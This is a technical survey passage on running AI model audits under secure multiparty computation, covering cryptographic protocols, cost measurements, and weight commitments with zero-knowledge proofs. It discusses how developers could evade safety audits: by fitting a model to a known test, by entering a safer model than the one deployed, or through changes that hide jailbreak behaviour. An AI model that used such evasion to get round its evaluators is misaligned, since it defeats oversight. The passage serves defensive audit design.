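A real table for 64-bit numbers would have 2⁶⁴ entries, so function secret sharing compresses it. Each party gets a random seed and a short list of corrections, from which it could grow a binary tree with one leaf per table entry. The corrections make the two parties' trees agree everywhere except along one secret path, so their outputs cancel at every leaf but one. Each party computes only the branch that leads to the opened number, so its work and key length depend on the depth of the tree. By a formula in *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a key that marks a single point among 2⁶⁴ takes 7,607 bits, just under 1 KB. Keys for comparisons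 add a value at each level, so that the outputs separate the leaves on one side of the secret path from those on the other.

Like Beaver's method, this one opens a value behind a random mask and relies on material that is prepared in advance and used only once. A key works for only one function at one mask, while a triple works for any multiplication. A triple also gives perfect privacy, but a key is only as safe as the pseudorandom generator that expands the seeds, which in Sigma is the AES cipher. A triple of 64-bit numbers takes up 24 bytes on each side, a small fraction of the size of a key.

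The length of a key can leak information about the mask *r*, and therefore about *x*. In the example, masking turns the negative numbers, 50 to 99, into 91 to 99 and 0 to 40, so a comparison key has to describe two intervals. A mask of 50 would turn them into 0 to 49, a single interval, which might need a shorter key. *FuseFSS* pads all keys for the same function to one length, which raises the time for one test GELU operation from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

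FuseFSS is a compiler that turns each non-linear function into the same short sequence of steps, whereas earlier systems had a hand-written protocol for each function. After the masked opening, one key gives the parties shares of the comparison results. A second key gives them shares of the coefficients of the polynomial for the input's region, and they evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples. On BERT-Base, FuseFSS cut the time for softmax from Sigma's 356 milliseconds to 160, and finding the largest score takes nearly half of that time.

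Rescaling uses the same techniques. Mohassel and Zhang introduced a method in which each party rescales its own share, and CrypTen uses it, but Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues point out that it has since turned out to be insecure. Sigma replaces it with an exact protocol. In FuseFSS, rescaling takes about 18% of the time for BERT-Base.

### From image models to language models

In 2020, Delphi prepared the matrix products with homomorphic encryption before the client's input arrived. It handled comparisons with garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a Boolean circuit and the other evaluates it. The same year, CrypTFlow2 replaced garbled circuits with more efficient comparisons based on oblivious transfer, and could run large image-recognition networks. In 2022, Cheetah used faster encrypted matrix products and newer forms of oblivious transfer.

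Iron applied these ideas to transformers in 2022, and BOLT and BumbleBee then reduced the traffic. On BERT-Base with 128 tokens, Lu and colleagues measured 76.5 GB for Iron, 59.6 GB for BOLT and 6.4 GB for BumbleBee. In earlier encrypted matrix products, most of the numbers in each returned ciphertext were useless, and BumbleBee saves traffic by packing the useful ones together. It could also run LLaMA-7B, at about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and shares for softmax, GELU and normalisation. On graphics processors, it is on average 9.8 times faster than BOLT and 2.1 times faster than BumbleBee.

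In 2024, Sigma used a dealer and function secret sharing on graphics processors. It ran Llama2-7B in 23 seconds and the 13-billion-weight version in 38 seconds, and was 12 to 19 times faster than the best earlier system with the same kind of preparation. Its advantage over BumbleBee is harder to judge, because BumbleBee needs no dealer and ran on ordinary processors.

### Measurements from 2026

The fastest recent two-party systems still assume a dealer and semi-honest parties. FuseFSS ran on two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics cards, one for each party. Zhao and Fang used two older A100 cards with a 10 GB/s link. The table gives times for one pass through the model, which produces at most one new token.

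| System | Model | Prompt | Time | Data sent | Offline keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS | BERT-Base | 128 tokens | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB | 13.7 GB |
| FuseFSS | GPT-Neo | 128 tokens | 5.1 s | 3.9 GB | 65.7 GB |
| FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B | 64 tokens | 8.9 s | – | 134 GB |
| FuseFSS | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | 10.6 s | – | 160 GB |
| SOAL (Zhao and Fang), with Sigma's protocols | GPT-2 | 1,024 tokens | 18.5 s | 13.3 GB | 165 GB |
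| SOAL, with CrypTen's protocols | Llama2-7B | 512 tokens | 194 s | 261 GB | – |
| SOAL, with CrypTen's protocols | Mixtral 8x7B | 512 tokens | 668 s | 985 GB | – |

*FuseFSS* treats the model's weights as public unless it states otherwise. An audit needs hidden weights, and the paper's non-linear protocols also work in that case.

SOAL speeds up secure inference by controlling where a language model's extreme values occur. The numbers that enter Llama2-7B's normalisation steps range from about 0.00001 to 1,000, and a secure protocol must handle that whole range. The largest occur at a few tokens, such as the first full stop, the first line break and the marker that opens a text. Zhao and Fang put these tokens in front of every prompt, so that the extreme values occur there and the remaining numbers lie in a narrow range. The parties can then start from a good guess, and normalisation takes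 two repetitions of the approximation instead of 11. Softmax also becomes faster, because over 90% of the largest scores now fall in a few known positions and the parties compare only those. Together, these changes roughly halve CrypTen's time on GPT-2 and Llama2-7B.

Rankings across papers are unreliable. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems. Only 395 of the 1,891 possible pairs share a workload, and only one pair is directly comparable when the security assumptions, accuracy and overheads counted must also match. Better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the 62 papers but never accounted for a headline speed-up by itself. *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same problem by rerunning representative systems under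 standard settings.

### What distance does to the cost

The time for a run follows a simple formula:

time = computation + bytes ÷ bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time.

*FuseFSS* gives the figures for BERT-Base with 128 tokens. Computation takes 1.02 seconds and each party sends 0.891 GB, or 1.782 GB in both directions. The paper's totals imply about 1,116 rounds. On a local link with 1 GB/s and a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds, the time is

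1.02 + 1.782 ÷ 1 + 1,116 × 0.0005 = 1.02 + 1.78 + 0.56 = 3.36 seconds.

Between two organisations in the same region, with 400 MB/s and a round trip of 4 milliseconds, it is

1.02 + 1.782 ÷ 0.4 + 1,116 × 0.004 = 1.02 + 4.46 + 4.46 = 9.94 seconds.

Sending the 13.7 GB of keys over the second link would take another 34 seconds, more than three times as long as the run itself.

Huang and colleagues compared the two treatments of non-linear steps on the same hardware, using CrypTen for conversion to bits and Sigma for function secret sharing. They also tested fully homomorphic encryption, in which the auditor sends an encrypted prompt and the developer does all the computation on it. The times are for one prompt on BERT-Base. The homomorphic times are partly estimates because the model's largest layer did not fit on the graphics card.

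| Link | Bits: online only | Bits: with offline phase | Function secret sharing: online only | Function secret sharing: with offline phase | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 8.2 s | 9.1 s | 2.3 s | 24 s | 149 s |
| 1 GB/s, 70 ms | 186 s | 187 s | 34 s | 55 s | 149 s |
| 70 MB/s, 70 ms | 232 s | 243 s | 47 s | 301 s | 149 s |

The first two rows differ only in delay, so the difference between them gives the number of rounds: about 2,500 for bits and 450 for function secret sharing. But the totals in *FuseFSS* imply about 1,140 rounds for Sigma, the same function secret sharing system. Because these estimates disagree, an auditor planning a long-distance run should measure the rounds first.

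On the slowest link, function secret sharing has the fastest online phase but the slowest total time, because the total includes moving the keys. If the dealer delivers the keys on fast disks, only the online time matters. Reading keys at 1 GB/s would cut the number of prompts per hour to 12% of the online rate, but a set of drives reading at 10 GB/s would remove nearly all of this delay.

Unlike most users of these systems, an auditor has all its prompts ready at the start. The parties can therefore open numbers for many prompts in the same round, so the delay no longer multiplies with the number of prompts. On the link with 1 GB/s and a delay of 70 milliseconds, running 500 prompts one at a time would take 26 hours with conversion to bits and 7.6 hours with function secret sharing, including the offline phase. At the speeds that Huang and colleagues measured for batches of 128, conversion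 to bits would take about 1 hour and function secret sharing 3.3 hours. Conversion to bits becomes the faster method because batching reduces the number of rounds but not the number of keys that function secret sharing needs. With the keys already in place, function secret sharing would take 19 minutes.

### What written answers would take

BERT-Base classifies text but does not write answers. To find out whether a model gives harmful help, the auditor usually needs a full reply, which the model writes one token per pass. Replying to 500 prompts with 200 tokens each takes 100,000 passes.

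At the speed of FuseFSS on LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, 100,000 passes would take about 10 days and use 13 petabytes of keys. At SOAL's speed for 512-token prompts, they would take 224 days. These calculations are pessimistic because they assume each new token requires a pass over the whole text. In practice, a model stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens and processes only the new one. The parties could store these keys and values as shares.

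The offline material would not shrink in proportion. For LLaMA-7B, it grows from 69 GB at 16 tokens to 134 GB at 64, so about 47 GB does not depend on the length of the prompt. Masks for 7 billion 64-bit weights would take up roughly that much. If the 47 GB consists of these masks, the parties could avoid most of it after the first pass by keeping the masked weights, as with matrix triples. Each token would then need about 1.4 GB, and the whole test about 140 TB. For comparison, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* puts the keys for one query to LLaMA2-7B at 256 GB.

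At $0.02 per GB, the Amazon cloud price that Huang and colleagues used, moving 140 TB costs about $2,800 and moving 13 petabytes about $270,000. A test that needs only one token per prompt, such as a multiple-choice exam, avoids most of this cost. If the parties also want a second model to grade the answers without revealing them, they have to pay for its passes too.

### Savings that change the model

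Even a carefully designed protocol runs a slightly different model, because it rounds numbers to fixed-point values. The effect on ordinary benchmarks is small. In *FuseFSS*, the accuracy of BERT and GPT models stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the originals, and was sometimes higher.

MPCFormer, a 2023 system, goes further by replacing GELU with 0.125*x*² + 0.25*x* + 0.5, which needs only one multiplication of hidden numbers. At *x* = 3 this gives 2.375 instead of 2.996, and at *x* = −3 it gives 0.875 instead of almost 0. The designers therefore have to retrain the model to make up for the errors. Zhao and Fang say that such replacements raise doubts about the validity of the new model.

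| Change | Example | Saving | Reported effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler functions, with retraining | MPCFormer | Avoids the exact GELU | 1–2% lower performance |
| Fine-tuning to suit the protocol | Marill | 3.6 to 11.3 times faster than with standard fine-tuning | Typically keeps over 90% of performance |
| Dropping the less important half of the tokens, sometimes repeatedly | SecDTD | Up to 4.47 times faster | No loss of accuracy on the language tasks tested |
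| Extra tokens before the prompt | SOAL | About twice as fast | Slightly worse at predicting text |

*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes Marill.

A closer approximation can avoid retraining. *CRAfT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) approximates GELU with trigonometric functions in four rounds. Between −3 and 3, this approximation is more accurate than one commonly used in ordinary software. Together with a new way of packing encrypted data for several clients, it reduces each client's long-distance traffic by 38.4% compared with BumbleBee.

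Benchmark averages are weak evidence that a changed model will behave the same way in a safety test, so the auditor's exact result for the changed model may not hold for the deployed one. If the deployed model gives harmful help on 7% of 500 prompts, that is 35 answers, and a change that affects 1% of the prompts could move the count by five. Fine-tuning can alter when a model refuses. Dropping tokens could remove the odd strings of characters that make some jailbreaks work, which would make the deployed model look safer than it is.

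The two sides can check for this without revealing anything secret by running published safety prompts on both the deployed model and the altered one, then comparing the answers one by one. Close agreement would support the result on the private prompts, as long as the published and private prompts are similar. An auditor could also insist on systems such as Sigma and FuseFSS, which keep the original functions and approximate them closely.

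Some designers save time by weakening privacy instead. *PermLLM* (2024) uses Beaver triples for the matrix products but does the non-linear steps on values in shuffled order. It generates a token with ChatGLM-6B within three seconds over a long-distance link. Das and colleagues cite a later attack that recovers weights from systems protected by shuffling, so a developer with a valuable model should avoid this method.

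### The distance to frontier models

According to Das and colleagues, the largest model anyone has run with conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, the same size as Sigma's largest test. Zhao and Fang ran a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 systems that use homomorphic encryption, which run models of up to 8 billion weights.

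Production models exceed a trillion weights, which is about 77 times the size of the largest model tested with Sigma and 21 times the size of Mixtral. Das and colleagues also found that most tests use models of BERT's size and assume that both parties follow the protocol. They estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours for each token, gigabytes of traffic during the run, and terabytes of communication for a one-time setup. At ten minutes per token, near the lower end of that range, generating the example's 100,000 tokens one at a time would take almost two years.

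*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that runs Llama 2-70B, a model with 70 billion public weights, on a client's private prompts using two servers that do not collude. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than Sigma and puts no extra load on the servers. An auditor could use it to test an open model without revealing the prompts, but a developer could not use it with secret weights, because both servers need the weights.

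## From 2018: tests of private models carried out under secure computation

Since 2018, a few research teams have used secure computation to test a model, with one side supplying the weights and the other supplying the test. The models tested range from a set of 32 decision trees to a language model with 7 billion weights. None was a commercial developer's secret model.

### A seller who does not know the test

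Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emission limits in tests but not on the road, because the company knew the test and designed its engines to run differently during it. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, argued that buyers of AI models face the same problem. They proved that for any finite test there is a model that gets every test question right and every other question wrong, which can be constructed by keeping the correct answers to the test questions and changing all the others. The buyer can therefore learn something from a good score only if the seller built the model without knowing the questions.

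Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed keeping one test secret and reusing it, with the buyer and seller computing the score under secure computation. A buyer could instead write a new test for every model, or hold one test on a fixed date, as colleges do with entrance exams, but both use up questions quickly. Secure computation also protects the seller, because a buyer who could inspect the model could pick questions it gets wrong and demand a lower price.

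The scores still leak information. A seller who submits many versions of a model can change one answer at a time and see whether the score changes. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore add random noise to the score and tell the seller only whether the model passed. They proved that *n* questions are then enough to test roughly *n*² models, even if sellers adapt each model to the earlier results.

The constants in the proof are large, however. Suppose a buyer wants 90% confidence that models scoring 10 percentage points above the pass mark will pass and models 10 points below it will fail. This takes about 6 million questions by the theorem's formulas. An auditor with 500 prompts can't rely on this guarantee, so it should replace its prompts after publishing a few results.

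Buchsbaum and colleagues timed only the prediction, without the proposal's noisy pass mark. In their experiment, a lender held a model that predicts the return on a loan, and a customer held 48 facts about their finances. Three servers ran the model on shares of both, using a protocol that stays secure if one server cheats. The prediction took 15.4 seconds, and each server exchanged about 125 MB with the others.

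### Chest X-rays from seven sites

Hospitals want to try a diagnostic model on their own patients before they buy it, but they can't easily send out patient data, and the vendor doesn't want to hand over the model. Soin, Bhatu and colleagues tested a way to avoid both transfers in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021). They used CrypTFlow2, a two-party system that needs no dealer and assumes that both sides follow the protocol. The model, an entry in a research competition, has 7 million weights and estimates the probability of each of 14 findings in a chest X-ray. They tested it on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India.

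Each image took 15 minutes under the protocol, 3,000 times as long as the 0.3 seconds it took without protection, and required 60 GB of traffic. Processing the images one after another would take 12 days and 69 TB of traffic. The hospital and the vendor could reduce the time by processing many images in parallel, since no image depends on another.

Soin and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. The average across conditions was 0.89 on one set of images and 0.90 on the other, both with and without the protocol. Using the protocol changed the result for any single condition by at most 0.02, well within the margin of error.

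They argue that even a slow protocol can save time overall, because legal agreements for sharing data or models can take weeks or months, but they did not compare the costs. The hospital also received the model's output for every image, not just an accuracy figure.

### Fairness audits that reveal only the totals

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents a library of protocols for testing whether a company's model makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another. An investigator holds data about people, including sensitive facts such as their gender, and the company holds the model that classifies them. The protocols reveal only the final statistics.

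After the parties have run the model on shares, they hold three hidden bits for each person:

- *g*, which is 1 if the true answer is positive
- *p*, which is 1 if the model's answer is positive
- *a*, which is 1 if the person belongs to the protected group

A false positive in the protected group has *g* = 0, *p* = 1 and *a* = 1. The expression *pa* − *gpa* equals 1 in this case and 0 in all others, so its sum over everyone is the number of false positives in that group. Four multiplications of hidden numbers per person give the parties every count they need for both groups. They then divide to get the error rates, and each sends its shares of the rates to the investigator.

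An auditor could get the percentage in the running example the same way. If the parties hold a hidden bit for each of the 500 answers, they can add up their shares and reveal only the total, 35.

Pentyala and colleagues timed audits of two models. The figures include the preparation of the triples.

| Model | Test data | Computing parties | Semi-honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, 47 weights | 200 people | Two | 3.3 s | 239 s |
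| Credit scoring, 47 weights | 200 people | Three | 1.4 s | 6.4 s |
| Emotion recognition, 1.48 million weights | 56 images | Two | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |
| Emotion recognition, 1.48 million weights | 56 images | Three | 30 s | 199 s |

Classifying the images took all but 229 seconds of the 11.9 hours, so computing the statistics adds little time. Adding a third server made the audit of the larger model about 200 times faster, but this setting assumes that at most one of the three servers is dishonest.

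Pentyala and colleagues argue that auditors can use the strictest security because an audit, unlike live speech recognition, doesn't need immediate results. That is reasonable for 56 images and a model with 1.48 million weights, but the same protocols would take years for a model thousands of times larger.

### TRUCE and language models

People who write tests for language models often reveal them by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by running them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, built an open-source platform that lets a model's owner and a test's owner produce a score without sharing the model or the test.

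TRUCE offers several arrangements, including a trusted third party, an enclave and secure two-party computation. The two-party computation uses Sigma, so it needs a dealer and assumes that both parties follow the protocol. Both parties also know the model's architecture. Each party had one Nvidia H100 graphics card, and a 24-gigabit-per-second (3 GB/s) link connected them.

| Model and test | Samples | Arrangement | Time per sample | Total data sent |
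|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST-2 | 1,821 | Trusted third party | 0.00137 s | 0.40 GB |
| | | Enclave | 0.00161 s | 0.40 GB |
| | | Secure computation | 1.322 s | 1,442.13 GB |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI | 5,010 | Trusted third party | 0.00832 s | 25.60 GB |
| | | Enclave | 0.00845 s | 25.60 GB |
| | | Secure computation | 12.157 s | 75,711.03 GB |
| Llama2-7B on LAMBADA | 5,153 | Trusted third party | 0.05298 s | 25.53 GB |
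| | | Enclave | 0.05354 s | 25.53 GB |
| | | Secure computation | 12.269 s | 198,996.58 GB |
| VGG16 on ImageNet-1k | 10,000 | Trusted third party | 0.00055 s | 0.69 GB |
| | | Enclave | 0.00058 s | 0.69 GB |
| | | Secure computation | 0.329 s | 3,166.97 GB |

In SST-2, a model classifies whether a film review is positive. In IndicXNLI, it determines whether one sentence in an Indian language follows from another, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage. VGG16 is an image model.

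For Llama2-7B, secure computation is 232 times slower than an unprotected run. The whole test takes 17.6 hours instead of about 4.5 minutes, and each sample generates 38.6 GB of traffic. For Airavata, a Hindi model, the slowdown is 1,461-fold because its unprotected run is much faster per sample. The two models take almost the same time per sample under secure computation, so the larger slowdown doesn't mean that Airavata is harder to protect.

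The traffic figure for Llama2-7B is hard to explain. Sending 38.6 GB in one direction over this link would take 12.9 seconds, longer than the whole run, so the figure must count both directions. Airavata generates only 15.1 GB of traffic per sample, although the two models are about the same size. Gupta and colleagues, who built Sigma, measured 12.07 GB for Llama2-7B on a slightly longer input. If the true figure is close to Airavata's, the test would generate about 78 TB instead of 199 TB.

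Neither figure includes the time needed to deliver the dealer's keys. Gupta and colleagues measured 255 GB of keys for one pass of Llama2-7B over 128 tokens. Rajore and colleagues timed samples of 100 tokens, each of which should need at least 200 GB. Delivering 200 GB over a 24 Gb/s link takes 67 seconds, more than five times the reported run time per sample. For all 5,153 samples, the dealer would have to deliver at least 1 petabyte, which would take four days or more. An auditor would need to allow about five days for the test, rather than 17.6 hours, unless the dealer delivered the keys on disks or over several links.

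### How far the protected score can differ

Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of seven language models with and without Sigma, using 13 combinations of model and test, to see how much its rounding changes a model's answers. On the LAMBADA test, which TRUCE also used, Llama2-7B scored 69.92% with Sigma and 70.17% without it, a net difference of about 13 passages out of 5,153.

In 12 of the 13 comparisons, the scores differed by less than one percentage point. The exception was BERT-Base on a test of 408 sentence pairs, where the score rose from 84.31% to 87.25%, a difference of 12 answers. A change of that size would matter a great deal in the running case, where the model gives harmful help on only 35 prompts.

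### Checking a test that the developer cannot see

A developer whose model scores badly may suspect that the hidden questions were unclear or wrongly marked. Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an independent checker review a random sample. If fewer than 95% of the questions are clear and correctly marked, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The checker learns those 100 questions, a fifth of the auditor's 500 prompts. If the developer did the checking, the auditor would have to discard those questions afterwards. A third organisation could do it instead, and would have to keep the questions secret but would never need access to the model.

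### Certifying robustness without seeing the weights

The tests described so far run a model on chosen inputs and score its answers. In July 2026, Song and colleagues used secure computation for a calculation that normally requires direct access to a model's weights. Their system, SecureCROWN, tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter the model's classification.

The model's owner enters the weights. The data owner enters an image, the largest change allowed to any pixel, the correct class and one rival class. The parties then compute a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class outscores the rival under any allowed change. If the bound is positive, no allowed change can make the rival class outscore the correct one. If it is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive, because the true margin may be higher than the bound.

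The difficulty is in the ReLU steps, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. CROWN, the existing method that Song and colleagues adapted, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the allowed changes let a number *z* vary from −1 to 3. Within that range, ReLU(*z*) is never above 0.75*z* + 0.75 and never below 0.75*z*. If the margin is 4 − ReLU(*z*), it is therefore at least

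4 − (0.75 × 3 + 0.75) = 1,

so this input is certified robust. In a real network, the method works backwards through all the layers and combines many such lines.

The slope of the lines depends on the range of *z*, which neither party may see. It should be 1 if *z* is always positive, 0 if *z* is always negative, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Song and colleagues cover all three cases with one formula. For a range from *l* to *u*, the slope is

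ReLU(*u*) ÷ (ReLU(*u*) + ReLU(−*l*)).

For −1 to 3, this gives 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. For 1 to 3, it gives 3 ÷ (3 + 0) = 1, and for −3 to −1 it gives 0. So the parties can do the same calculation for every neuron without learning which case applies.

SecureCROWN adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This could in principle produce a false certificate when the bound is very close to 0. In tests on eight networks, the protected and unprotected calculations gave the same verdict for every image.

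Only the data owner learns the bound, and the model's owner learns nothing. This guarantee assumes a trusted dealer and two parties that follow the protocol. Because the data owner receives an exact number instead of a yes or no, a developer should limit how many inputs an auditor can check.

A run takes between 0.1 and 200.5 seconds, depending on the network and the connection, and sends between 0.77 and 604 MB. The dealer's preparation takes up to 71 seconds and produces up to 31 GB of material. The slowest case is a network with ten layers of 200 neurons that classifies small colour images. Each run covers one rival class, and these images have ten classes.

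To estimate the overhead of malicious security, Song and colleagues programmed the same check in MP-SPDZ, a general library for secure computation, and ran it on a network with five layers of 256 neurons.

| Program | Protection | Online time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureCROWN | Semi-honest | 4.3 s | 113 MB |
| MP-SPDZ | Semi-honest | 183 s | 1.26 TB |
| MP-SPDZ | Malicious | 586 s | 10.88 TB |

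Even without protection against cheating, the general library is 43 times slower than SecureCROWN. A purpose-built version with authenticated triples might therefore take far less than 586 seconds, but Song and colleagues have not built one.

SecureCROWN can't yet certify a language model, because tight bounds for the attention steps are still hard to compute even when the weights are visible. It could in principle certify convolutional image networks, but Song and colleagues estimate that checking ResNet-18, a fairly small one, would take terabytes of traffic with their current method.

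### What a test with written answers would take

LAMBADA questions need only one-word answers, but the auditor in the running case needs full answers, which take one pass per token. According to *PermLLM*, cryptographic systems in May 2024 took at least several minutes per token, even on an ideal network. TRUCE's 12.269 seconds is much faster, but at that rate a 500-token answer would still take 1.7 hours, and 500 such answers would take 36 days.

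Even this estimate is too low if the parties process the whole text again for every token. The text grows from a prompt of 100 tokens to 600 tokens by the end of the answer, and the time per pass grows faster than the length. Gupta and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds for GPT-2 on 128 tokens, 7.5 seconds on 512 and 21.4 seconds on 1,024. If Llama2-7B slows down in the same proportion, the average pass would take about four times as long as the first. One answer would then take nearly 7 hours, and the whole test almost five months.

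The parties can avoid most of this work by caching the earlier tokens' attention keys and values as shares, so each later pass processes only one token. If the time fell in proportion to the number of tokens processed, a new token would take 0.12 seconds and an answer just over a minute, including the first pass over the prompt. All 500 answers would take about 10 hours.

Two parts of the work don't shrink with the number of tokens. For every pass, each party must still read its shares of all 7 billion weights, or 56 GB at 64 bits each. The number of rounds also stays about the same. Sigma takes about 95 rounds per layer on BERT-Base, which suggests about 3,000 for the 32 layers of Llama2-7B. At 4 milliseconds per round trip, the delay alone would add 12 seconds per token, cancelling the benefit of caching.

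If the parties have enough memory, they can solve both problems by batching all 500 prompts. They then read the weights once per step, and the delay adds only about 1.7 hours to the test.

The remaining time goes to delivering the keys. The prompts and answers total 300,000 tokens. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 GB per token, which assumes that the parties reuse the masked weights, the dealer has to supply 420 TB of keys, which takes 39 hours at 24 Gb/s. Under these favourable assumptions, the whole test would take about two days, most of it spent delivering keys. None of the studies above has timed a run like this, so the estimate is more a target for engineers than a forecast.

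The two sides must also decide who may read the answers. The simplest choice is to reveal each new token only to the auditor, who then enters it as the next input. The developer still sees neither the prompt nor the answer, and the auditor sees what any user of the model would see. If the auditor should learn only a percentage score, the tokens must stay hidden, and a second model has to grade the answers under the same protocol.

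### Which kinds of test are practical

The estimates below are for Llama2-7B on TRUCE's hardware. Production models are more than a hundred times larger.

| Kind of test | Work for each item | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One pass | 1.7 hours for 500 questions, plus 9 to 12 hours for the keys |
| Probe of internal activations | One pass or less | No more than for multiple choice, once the probe exists |
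| Written answers of 500 tokens | 500 passes | About two days for 500 prompts with caching, almost five months without |
| Agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens | Thousands of passes | At least 7 hours for one task, plus 26 hours for the keys |

Multiple-choice tests are practical now at this size. After one pass, the parties compare the model's scores for the letters A to D, check the highest-scoring letter against the auditor's hidden answer key and add the result to a hidden total. Judging by the PrivFair timings, the scoring takes little time compared with running the model. An auditor could use such a test to check a model for knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen, but the test would not show whether the model refuses to explain this to a user.

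A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of something, such as deception, in a model's activations. Llama2-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers in every layer, so a simple probe multiplies these by its own 4,096 weights, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. These multiplications are negligible next to the billions in a pass through the model. If the probe reads layer 16 of 32, the parties can also stop the pass halfway.

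Obtaining the probe is harder, because its maker needs activations from examples with known labels and the auditor isn't allowed to see any activations. The parties could train the probe on shares, as Mohassel and Zhang did with simple models of this kind in 2017. They should then reveal only the number of prompts that the probe flags. If the auditor received raw activations for prompts of its choice, it could infer some of the weights. Gupta and colleagues point out that secure inference doesn't prevent attacks based on the outputs.

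Agents are the least practical case. An agent writes a command, a program outside the model runs it, and the model reads the result as new text. The program needs the command in readable form. The auditor can hide the command from the developer by running the tools on its own computers, unless the test depends on tools that only the developer has.

The larger obstacle is the amount of data and time required. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens in one task would use 280 TB of keys, even with caching. The true figure would be higher, because each new token has to attend to a much longer text than in the other tests. Batching also helps less, since the parties can run separate tasks in parallel but can't start an agent's next step until the previous command has finished.

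## From 2023: what a correct run leaves unproved

A protocol with malicious security, such as SPDZ with its tags, guarantees that the auditor receives the correct result of the agreed computation on whatever numbers the two parties entered. The guarantee doesn't cover where those numbers came from. If the developer sells a model that gives harmful help on 7% of the auditor's prompts but enters a safer one that does so on 1%, the auditor receives a result of 1% even though the protocol ran correctly.

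Chen and colleagues likewise note that no protocol in the SPDZ family can verify a model's accuracy or ensure that the parties run the claimed model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that better models can cost more to run, which gives providers a financial reason to serve customers a different model from the one they advertised.

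### Tying the audit to one model

The usual remedy is a commitment, a published value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer joins a long random number to the weights, runs both through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the result, which may be only 32 bytes long. Nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that gives the same value, so the developer can't change the model afterwards. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights. Without it, a rival who suspected the product was an unaltered open model could hash that model and compare the two values.

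A commitment is useful only if the parties confirm during the audit that the weights entering the protocol are the committed ones, and customers later get evidence that their answers come from the same weights. Without the second check, the developer could commit to a safer model, pass the test with it and sell a different one.

South and colleagues supply that evidence with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The developer proves that a given answer came from running the hidden weights on a given input, and each proof includes a hash of the weights. A customer who finds the same hash in the published test results knows that the tested model produced the answer.

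These proofs take a lot of computing. For a language model with about 250,000 weights, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219 GB key to prove a single pass, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. They therefore suggest that developers answer at once and prove later, or prove only the answers that customers challenge. If a developer used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Customers choose which answers to challenge after receiving them, so the developer can't use the right model only for the answers that will be checked.

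A commitment to the weights also leaves out much of what customers use, such as the developer's standing instructions and the filters around the model. The developer would have to commit to those as well. After each round of fine-tuning, the developer would have to make a new commitment, and the old audit would no longer apply.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a protocol that extends commitments back to training. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. A user can then propose any function of the data and weights, such as whether the training set contains a certain copyrighted work, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. An audit can cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for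 an image classifier. By comparison, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image network under maliciously secure computation could require 5 petabytes of traffic, which would cost $450,000 in cloud fees. ZKAudit does not protect against a developer that manipulates the training data before committing to them.

*Show Me You Comply* (2025) argues that full zero-knowledge auditing is the right tool for audits on demand, where lighter methods can't match its guarantees. However, a serious drawback for the auditor in the running case is that the developer would need to read the 500 prompts, because whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof must know all the data it concerns.

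### Committed weights and hidden prompts

Chen and colleagues designed Conan to combine a committed model with private queries. The developer first commits to its weights and proves in zero knowledge that they reach the claimed accuracy on a test set the client chose. The developer sees this test set. The two parties then use secure computation to run the client's private queries on the same weights. The commitment consists of tags whose key the client holds, so a developer that swaps the weights between the two phases fails the tag check.

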